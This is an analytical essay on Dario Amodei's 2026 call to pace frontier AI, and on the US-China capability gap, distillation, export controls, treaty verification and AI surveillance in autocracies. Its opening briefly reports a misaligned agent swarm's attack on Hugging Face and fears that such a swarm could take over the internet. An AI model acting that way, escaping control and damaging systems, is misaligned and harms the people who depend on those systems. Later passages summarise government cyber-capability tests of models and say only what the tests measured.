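On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them, much as psychologists couldn't learn much about people by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it helped to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned swarm of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

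Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits outside evaluators with employee-like access, the arrangement that Karpf distrusts. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, since competition law is suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back.
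3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wants time for safety work, which pacing could provide without stopping training. He thinks even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

The second step has a limit. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Slowing uses up a lead just as pausing does. If American companies with a six-month lead halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would be gone after a year, and the Americans would have gained six months for safety. Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" in May, so Amodei's rule seems to allow less time than the year or two he hopes for.

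This explains why an essay about slowing down also calls for tighter controls on China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. Amodei believes these measures could widen the lead significantly over three to five years and so give the democracies more time. The arithmetic also depends on Chinese companies keeping their pace without American models to learn from. If much of their progress comes from copying, they would slow down too, and the rule would be less strict than it looks.

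Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control and then treating it as China's obedient weapon. That is not quite fair, because Amodei warns that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks and that, even if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. But tying restraint to the lead is a weakness in his position, because it makes a safe pace depend on weakening China, whose cooperation the third step requires.

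In the second part of the essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. He also set out principles for a federal law, including audited risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and wanted states to remain free to go further. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as still calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first.

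Mowshowitz agrees with much of the essay but wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. His answer would separate the objection about China from the belief that Anthropic can build the technology safely, for which Mowshowitz sees little argument. Mowshowitz also reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they are protecting trade secrets. If Anthropic is reluctant to show its secrets to evaluators it chose, Washington and Beijing will be far more reluctant to show theirs to each other.

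### Trump's refusal

Trump rejected the idea within a day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he allowed for some guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Asked whether the industry should slow down, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way". On Truth Social he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also called the warnings "a hoax" in a live call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

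Trump and his former AI adviser, David Sacks, gave nearly opposite reasons for distrusting the companies. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into bankruptcy. Sacks suspected that the rules would protect them from newer competitors. He also made a better argument, that if the unreleased models were frightening, the companies could slow down without anyone's permission. He wrote that they had a motive to do so because they might be liable for a damaging cyberattack. Anthropic's later delay shows that a company can act alone. But acting alone has limited effect, as the employees explained in their statement, because a company that slows by itself loses ground to competitors who may be less careful.

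Opponents of pacing said it would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, backed Trump's instinct that whoever wins AI wins. The Chinese government evidently didn't think the plan would help China.

### Beijing's answer

Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, accused Amodei of "fearmongering" and said all parties should work together on AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In response to separate American accusations of distillation, the commerce ministry said that many companies used the technique and that the United States wanted a monopoly.

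The most pointed criticism appeared in another Global Times article, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik republished as *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). In it, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang finds it contradictory to say that global pacing needs China's participation while trying to widen the lead over China. Aschenbrenner and Bessent would reply that China will negotiate only with a country that is ahead. Both views may be partly right, because a lead can push a rival to negotiate and also make it suspicious of the leader's proposals.

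China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls on states to keep AI under human control, test systems according to their risk, and discuss an international governing institution within the United Nations. It opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation for global AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. He offered to share Chinese experience and products, particularly with developing countries.

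Two months later the vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the UN Security Council that AI must "remain under human control" and that states should prevent weapons that kill without human intervention. CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons* reports that he also called for a non-discriminatory environment and opposed "unilateralism and protectionism".

China's proposals for equal access and an end to technological barriers would suit China, which is behind and wants American chips. The rules Amodei prefers would likewise suit the United States, which is ahead. China's proposals also set no limit on how fast companies may improve their strongest models, so they leave the question he raises unresolved. Human control of AI is the most promising common ground. Beijing has stated it as a principle for years and has good reason to mean it, since the ruling party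 tolerates no rival power at home.

### Whether a treaty could hold

Aschenbrenner objects to a treaty on superintelligence because he thinks a secret crash programme would be too tempting. Katzke and Futerman reply that people who argue this way still assume a prisoner's dilemma. If racing is as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman believe, a government has little to gain by cheating. Inspectors then don't need to catch every violation, only to make each side confident enough that the other is complying.

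That reply works for a government that shares their view of the dangers. A government that thinks it could control the system and keep the prize would still be tempted, so the treaty also has to make cheating slow. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran attempted this by limiting the country's centrifuges and enriched uranium stock so that it would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. A year was long enough for inspectors to notice and for other governments to respond.

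A treaty on AI could use the same method, by limiting the chips in any one place and stopping development well short of the dangerous level. Katzke and Futerman think large training centres would be easy to see from outside, and that whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into the chips could add to what satellites find. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given level of AI requires, whereas uranium doesn't become easier to enrich each year. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that such algorithmic progress, or training spread over many sites, would make verification harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run people could develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. A limit on compute would therefore only delay the danger, and negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit.

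Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because the access needed to prove compliance often reveals military secrets. Inspection works best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and isn't integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, but the evidence since then is less favourable. Companies train their strongest models partly to sell them, Anthropic's public and restricted models are versions of the same system, and a company could do much of the work of self-improvement with models it already runs for customers. An inspector would have to distinguish self-improvement work from customer work inside the same building.

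Punishing a violation would be harder still. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think the fear of such a conflict might be enough to deter violations. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes that the United Nations begin work on verification before the next big advance, and that a body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition certify dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. That would give the countries most exposed to the risks a voice, but the body could restrict an American or Chinese system only if Washington and Beijing let it.

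The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, so better inspection couldn't have prevented its failure. Katzke and Futerman likewise think a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than verification.

Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend starting with joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if governments never agree on any limits. Neither side could gain a sudden advantage by leaving such a project. If one side built a superintelligence anyway, it would at least know more about how to control the system.

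## How large a lead would be decisive, and how large it is

Under Amodei's rule, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so policy depends on how many months ahead they are. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, but most measurements in 2026 put it between three and eight. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much advantage a month's lead gives, which depends mostly on how much AI speeds up the making of weapons.

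### An illustration: what a month of lead is worth

As a hypothetical example, suppose AI makes military research ten times as fast as it is today, and the rival's AI is seven months behind. In seven months the leader does 70 months of research at today's pace, so its designs are nearly six years ahead. A 24-month lead would put them 20 years ahead, the low end of Aschenbrenner's estimate of the technological lead in the Gulf War.

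If AI only triples the speed of research, a seven-month lead equals less than two years of ordinary progress, and a 24-month lead equals six years. To get 20 years ahead at this speed, a country would need a lead of almost seven years.

Turning a design into a weapon also takes time. Suppose the leader needs a year to build the weapons and train people to use them, and the rival uses that year to catch up, either by copying the designs or by finding a defence that doesn't require a factory. The leader's usable lead is then 12 months shorter.

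| Assumptions | 7-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Research 10 times as fast, no delay | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| Research 3 times as fast, no delay | 1.8 years | 6 years |
| Research 10 times as fast, a year to field | none | 10 years |
| Research 3 times as fast, a year to field | none | 3 years |

For a seven-month lead, the year of building matters more than research speed, because it cancels the advantage however fast the research goes. For a 24-month lead, research speed matters more, because cutting it from tenfold to threefold removes 14 years of the 20-year advantage, while the year of building removes 10. The two assumptions matter equally at a lead of about 17 months.

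Subtracting a full year from the lead understates the leader's advantage if the rival also needs a year to build its weapons. The leader's weapons would then arrive in month 12 and the rival's equivalents in month 19, giving the leader seven months to use them. But the rival, which may have nuclear weapons, would also have had a year's warning. Hacking tools and new software for existing drones avoid nearly all of this delay. A short lead therefore matters most in software, where Anthropic's claim that a regime could field a new capability "in weeks, not years" is most believable.

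The table also assumes that the speed of research stays constant. If it rose steadily from three to thirty times the ordinary rate during the seven months, the average would be about 16 times, and the lead would be worth nearly ten years of ordinary research. This is how Aschenbrenner can think that a few months might be decisive. Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up military research, so anyone who calls a given lead decisive or trivial is assuming a value for that speedup.

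### Measuring the gap

Analysts usually measure the gap by taking a Chinese model's score and finding the date when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The smallest gap was four months and the largest 14.

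The estimated lag for a single model is rough. DeepSeek-V3.2, near the end of Epoch's data, came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from that April, which puts it seven and a half months behind. But Epoch gives V3.2 a margin of error from 141 to 147. The bottom of that range matches a small OpenAI model from January 2025, and the top almost matches xAI's Grok 4 from July, so the true lag could be anywhere from five to ten months.

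In May 2026 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks in fields from mathematics to hacking, and kept the questions for two of them private so that companies could not train on them. In July CAISI (2026) judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but was still behind the leading American models.

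Then Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests, which cover the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

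A week after the release, British and American government testers published much less flattering results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32 per cent on a benchmark of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. At worst, such a flaw lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. K3 achieved this for none of the 41, while the best American models did so for about 20. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

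These hacking tests matter more to the argument about power than web design does, because a short lead in hacking could be used quickly. The tests cover few tasks, and nobody was defending the network. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to see their full abilities. Still, K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights, which would let anyone with the hardware try the same. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, had reached step 11.

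Many other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a rough proxy for comparing China with America, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla's September estimate was 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete.

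Raschka, who has tracked open-weight releases since May 2024, finds the smallest gaps. He uses one fixed version of a public index, so that old and new models face the same tests, and dates each open model from the day its weights appear. HeadTopics (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a gap dated this way grows by a day every day until the next open release closes some of it.

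### Why the answers differ

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones but only 4 to 6 on the public ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the questions can leak into training data, so the private figure is probably the better guide to the gap on problems the models have never seen.

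Some comparisons measure the lead in points instead of months. Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart in 2026, which Caixin Global (2026) summarised as near parity. Where top models score close together, a gap of a few per cent may still represent half a year of progress.

Release dates understate the American lead over China. A late 2026 ChinaTalk analysis notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush to release theirs. The writer adds about two months to the lead to allow for this, though that is a personal estimate.

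Models also appear at irregular intervals, so a Chinese score seldom matches an American one exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 proposes fitting smooth trend lines to both countries' scores, because picking the nearest American model above or below makes the gap look too small or too large. The time since the leader was at the follower's current level can also differ from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. China could be seven months behind in the first sense and need a year to reach America's current level. The second number determines how long a lead can be used, and nobody can measure it in advance.

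A follower with a good model may also struggle to run it. Mozilla's settings for Kimi K3 call for 64 or more specialised chips, and the best open model that fits on one server scores well below the best open model overall. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, but the evidence for this limitation of open models comes from Mozilla's own data.

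Taken together, the measurements suggest a gap of about seven months in general ability. The gap is probably shorter in everyday coding and longer in serious hacking and in tasks nobody could practise for. If research ran three times as fast, a seven-month lead would amount to less than two years of military progress.

### How far behind China would be on its own

Some of China's progress depends on America's. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are about 6 to 7 months behind, but would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. It compares this to drafting in cycling, where riding close behind the leader takes much less effort. Chinese laboratories can draft by distilling American models, copying efficiency tricks that American companies have shown to work, stealing secrets, or waiting a few months to buy the same training data for much less.

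The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Its researchers calculated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how ability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, roughly twice the observed lead. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's published experiments with its R1 model, the researchers estimated that distillation shortens the lead by about six and a half months.

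The two halves may fit together too neatly. Evidence on distillation is scarce, ChinaTalk says other estimates vary a good deal, and the compute figure is extrapolated from a past trend. Still, the calculation gives a useful rule of thumb. A sixteenfold compute ratio is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to about three and a quarter months per doubling.

Chinese companies might instead be making up for their shortage of chips by using the ones they have better. ChinaTalk doubts this, because American laboratories can run more experiments and are at least as likely to find efficiency improvements. Chinese inventions also spread to American companies, so they do little to narrow the gap. Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation.

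### What sustains the lead and what wears it down

Compute does most to sustain the American lead. Anthropic cites an analysis of production plans which expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That comparison leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon make. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many. Together, those figures would put Chinese output at about 0.25 per cent of America's. Estimates of Chinese production are clearly imprecise, but both put it at a small fraction of American production.

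Anthropic also cites a projection that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's whole AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. The ratio of 16 compares the leading laboratories now, so the two figures don't show that the lead would shrink.

Chinese companies have more compute than China's factories supply because they also use foreign chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access to data centres abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Using chips abroad was easier than smuggling them, because American law covered the sale of a chip but not its use over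 the internet. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in South-East Asia.

If Washington closed both routes completely, China would lose about 45 per cent of its compute. Assuming China's leading laboratories lost the same share, the compute ratio between the leading American and Chinese laboratories would rise from 16 to about 29. By the rule of thumb, this would add a little under three months to the American lead. Ending distillation would add about six and a half months. Doing both would bring the lead to roughly 16 months. On these figures, Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months is achievable, but only if enforcement is almost perfect.

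Distillation now happens on a very large scale. Anthropic counted about 16 million suspicious exchanges from Chinese developers in February 2026. By September the total was nearly 200 million, and Anthropic attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation is also a normal technique, which companies use to make small versions of their own models and sell as a service. American companies object to developers who distill their models without permission and evade their safeguards.

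The companies have fought back by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says testers who try to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Both companies are judging their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. When a model writes code on a customer's computer, the customer can also see what it does, even if its reasoning is hidden.

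Stealing a model's weights would shorten the lead more abruptly than distillation. If a Chinese spy copied an unreleased model, China would immediately have a better model than most Americans can use. It could fall behind again because it has far fewer chips for training the next model, although it would have learned a lot from studying the stolen one.

AI that improves AI could widen or narrow the American lead. Anthropic expects it to favour the country with more compute, but also says Chinese laboratories use American models in their own research. ChinaTalk thinks China has gained most from following America in coding by AI agents, and is closest to America there. AI research is mostly software work, so the American lead is probably smallest in the skill that matters most for self-improvement. In that case Washington can't count on self-accelerating research to preserve a small lead, unless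 compute matters much more than how well the AI codes.

### Whether export controls work

The reports from late 2026 are the best evidence that export controls hurt Chinese AI companies. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for foreign data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, sources told Reuters that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to the middle of 2027. Zhipu had already missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and one source thought the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

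Tencent's president has said that its model updates will come later. Alibaba's chief executive warned that its shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years. Both companies have other income and probably large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Smaller laboratories are more exposed because they lose money and need new models to attract the investment that keeps them going.

These reports show that Chinese companies expect to suffer, but not that the gap has widened. The rule was barely two weeks old at the start of December. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off, and some providers may get licences. The delay to GLM-5.5 began before the rule applied, and one source blamed it partly on better safeguards against distillation. Kyle Chan expects those safeguards to slow minor updates first and the compute rule to slow the large training runs behind new flagships, as Lin Feng reported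 for VOA in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. If he is right, the rule's effect will show up in 2027.

Companies are already adapting. Moonshot has looked for computing power in Europe and, according to one source, started distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to copy. A Chinese consultant thinks middlemen may lease computing power in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

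US chip controls seem to have limited how many people could use Chinese models more than how good the models were. Washington put Zhipu under its strictest chip sanctions in January 2025, and about six months later the company released GLM-4.5, one of the best open models of its day. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025) took this as proof that restrictions were counterproductive, and stressed that the model ran on only eight Nvidia chips. But running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it or serving millions of users. That same summer, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* described slow responses and usage limits at Chinese labs, and a complaint about speed that Moonshot acknowledged.

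A stronger objection is that controls help China's chipmakers. The Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, at Harvard, says their share of the Chinese market for AI chips rose from under 10 per cent before the controls of 2022 to nearly 50 per cent three years later. The bank UBS thinks it could approach 90 per cent in 2028. According to a column in the Hindustan Times, letting Chinese developers use chips abroad was a deliberate trade-off. It drew business away from China's own factories and might have let Americans see some of what the developers were doing.

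Market share can rise without compute rising much, though. If foreign chips vanished from China, domestic makers would have the whole of a smaller market, and they struggle to produce enough chips. CXMT is trying to make the fast memory that AI chips need, but only a fifth of what it produces is usable, and that memory is of a generation South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't make the most advanced chips and is expanding slowly, largely because it has trouble getting the tools.

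It is unclear how far Chinese laboratories have switched to domestic chips. The Rajawali institute says DeepSeek did not train V4 on Nvidia hardware. Anthropic, citing government and press reports, wrote in May 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned American chips. The two claims conflict if both refer to V4. Chan thinks the real test will be a strong Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips, and Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge calls 2027 "a critical year" for whether such chips can sustain long training runs.

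The controls have probably kept China further behind than it would have been. The gap has stayed at around seven months through years of restrictions, but this does not show that the controls failed. China has stayed this close with a sixteenth of the compute largely by finding ways around the restrictions and copying American models. The benefit may also be temporary. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks the shift to domestic chips could leave China less vulnerable later, so the case for the controls is strongest for those who think the next few years will be decisive.

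### What a slowdown would do to the gap

The earlier calculation, in which a six-month lead disappears after a year at half speed, is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese laboratories draw on American progress. In the newsletter essay *America First*, mtslive points out that laboratories that depend on frontier models may not be able to take the lead when progress in public American models slows.

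Modest safety rules would barely shorten America's lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists requirements such as publishing a safety policy, testing whether a model can help with mass-casualty attacks and telling the government if it can. Even if such rules took up 5 per cent of a company's compute, the lead would shrink by about a week, according to the rule of thumb.

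ChinaTalk looks at two bigger changes. The first is to restrict what companies can use, for example by capping their compute or limiting how much AI research they automate. ChinaTalk concludes that this would remove a substantial part of the lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in ability requires multiplying the compute. If American laboratories gave up half their compute, their lead from compute alone would fall from 13 months to just under 10. Chinese drafting would then leave them about three months ahead if it still won back six and a half months, or about five if it won back only half of the lead.

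That calculation is a poor guide to the effect of limiting automated research, because it relies on a trend from years when people did most of the research. If automated research is about to make progress much faster, a country that gave it up while its rival didn't could lose far more than three months. ChinaTalk's reassurance is therefore strongest for caps on compute and weakest for limits on automated research, the kind of slowdown that people worried about runaway AI want most.

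The other change is to keep developing models but delay their release. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would get new material to copy six months later. China's public models might catch up with America's, but the gap including unreleased models would stay about the same and might widen. The delay would give testers more time but would not slow the growth of AI's abilities. It would also leave a few people at each company with much better systems than anyone else has, which worries Davidson.

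Both changes would have to cover every leading American company. When Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder, Moonshot reportedly turned to Google and Meta, and if even one company kept releasing early, Chinese laboratories could follow it. Drafting would also continue after a slowdown began, because Chinese companies could still learn from existing models. ChinaTalk's conclusion that America could regulate alone without losing its lead is plausible for a slowdown of some months. It is much less secure for a slowdown of several years, during which China's chipmakers would be improving.

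### How far ahead would be far enough

The Institute for Progress recommends a longer American lead, to give Washington more time and leverage to manage the risks of AI that automates AI research. Amodei wants the lead as large as possible for the same reason. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance research group GovAI, heard several people in Washington say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far would be enough, none of them had a clear answer.

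Qian thinks no measured lead will ever feel large enough. Tests have repeatedly shown Chinese models to be months behind, yet people still describe China as catching up or about to win. She attributes this to a set of beliefs about China's other strengths, which she calls "but China". Whenever Chinese models look safely behind, someone can point to China's engineers, power stations or data.

She answers each of these. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't make up for missing chips. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the web, so laboratories in both countries train their models mostly on the same Western pages. Improvements increasingly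 come from specialised training after that stage, where China's data industry is less developed. She thinks people mistake China's ambitions and resources for achievements and abilities.

Qian is a little too confident about talent. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that more and more of them stay there to work. Both observations can be true, because the people who left before 2019 may remain in America while fewer new ones arrive. But that change would take years to matter, and she claims only that talent won't decide what happens during a pause lasting months.

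Chinese strength in robots and factories is harder to dismiss. People who see AI as a race often treat it as a reason to keep the largest possible lead in models, where America is ahead. If Ding is right about how countries become powerful, they are right to worry about adoption but wrong about the remedy, because another three months' lead on benchmarks won't help American factories use AI. Popularity is also a poor guide to who is ahead. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese in August 2026, but closed providers took 96 per cent of the revenue from models there during part of 2025.

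Qian explains the endless demand for a bigger lead mainly by anxiety, but uncertainty offers another reason. The lead a country needs depends on how much AI speeds up weapons research and how long the weapons take to build, and nobody knows either number. A cautious official can always pick values that make the present lead too small. Someone who wanted a lead before slowing down could still commit in advance to a figure and to what would happen once the country reached it. Anthropic does name a figure, but in its hopeful scenario for 2028 the lead has reached it and is still growing, and nobody slows down.

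## Whether AI strengthens autocracies more than democracies

A bigger American lead in AI would serve democracy, and not just the United States, only if the leading country's type of government matters. Amodei thinks it matters a great deal. He wrote in January 2026 that China has "hands down the clearest path" to an AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'*. Economists and political scientists have tested parts of this idea, mostly on facial recognition and other systems older than ChatGPT. Their work supports him on surveillance, but whether AI makes dictators secure is much less clear.

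In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts recalls that many people expected social media to spread democracy. Protesters used it to organise, but governments also used it to repress them, and Roberts expects AI to be used in both ways too.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Autocracies have usually been poor places to invent things, partly because people have less reason to build companies that a ruler can seize. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial recognition is an exception. They combined Chinese data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, almost three million government contracts, and the software releases of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI. Police and other public security bodies had signed 28,023 contracts with these companies. One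 police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally varies), local police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A booming city might have both more protests and a richer police force, so Beraja and colleagues also estimated the effect using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and protests elsewhere in China. This estimate was nearly twice as large. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new hires worked at desks.

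It was harder to tell whether the systems worked, because police bought them where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how prefectures responded to weather that normally brings more unrest. An extra standard deviation of AI that the police already owned reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter, and AI together with cameras reduced it by more than half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that policing mattered, not just the competence of local government.

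The result is good evidence that facial recognition dampens protest, but it supports a narrower claim than the title suggests. In average weather, more AI made almost no difference to unrest. Prefectures that had built up both AI and cameras saw somewhat more unrest, perhaps because police kept buying the technology where trouble was growing. The unrest counts also depend on news reports from a country that censors its press, although they roughly match Radio Free Asia's. Beraja and colleagues say that China does not owe its political stability mainly to AI.

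They also found that the suppliers benefited. In the two years after its first police contract in a troubled prefecture, a company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies were also three or four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another part of government, a large effect given that only about 1 per cent of companies with such police contracts had exported at all.

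Police contracts probably help companies because they come with money and data, including footage from street cameras. Contracts in quiet prefectures helped companies' commercial work about as much as contracts in prefectures with protests, so suppliers can benefit even when a government isn't suppressing unrest. Democracies also pay for inventions through defence and police budgets, but China's police can share footage of citizens more freely than courts elsewhere might allow. That footage helps companies train facial recognition systems. It helps much less with frontier models, which learn mainly from text that companies in democracies can also collect. A count of software releases also can't show whether any company made a breakthrough.

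### Selling surveillance abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which companies sold surveillance AI abroad. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. The researchers classified the buyers using Polity, a standard index of democracy, and grouped weak democracies with autocracies.

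Chinese companies were 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to countries in that group than to mature democracies, after accounting for their sales patterns in other advanced technology. American companies showed no such bias. Governments in the group were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, while mature democracies weren't. Three American companies had announced limits on such sales, but the Chinese pattern existed before the first of these limits was announced in 2018.

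Among autocracies and weak democracies, election quality fell most in the countries that bought the most surveillance systems from China during unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the purchases caused the decline, because they think a government that decides to tighten control may buy surveillance systems and weaken elections at the same time. They found a similar but less certain decline in countries that bought American systems during unrest.

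In their most striking comparison, only 1 of 21 heavy buyers later became a full democracy, against 5 of 23 light buyers. The numbers are very small. If purchases made no difference, chance alone would put at most one of the six new democracies among the heavy buyers about one time in nine.

The averages in their data also suggest that surveillance exports are not mainly a contest between China and America. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5 deals each, about 2.2 with Chinese companies and 0.8 with American ones. Nearly two-thirds therefore came from other countries, and the data include sellers such as Germany and Israel. An American lead would do little to reduce those sales unless Washington persuaded the other suppliers to stop. Mature democracies averaged about 18 deals each, and Beraja and colleagues found no sign that their elections suffered when they bought Chinese systems.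 So the buyer's institutions seem to matter more than the seller's nationality.

Some analysts think digital tools have helped dictatorships last longer. Democracy Digest cites Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, who calculated that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 since. AI can explain little of this increase, because few police forces had facial recognition before the 2010s. Many weaker dictatorships also fell around the end of the Cold War, and the more durable ones that remained raised the average.

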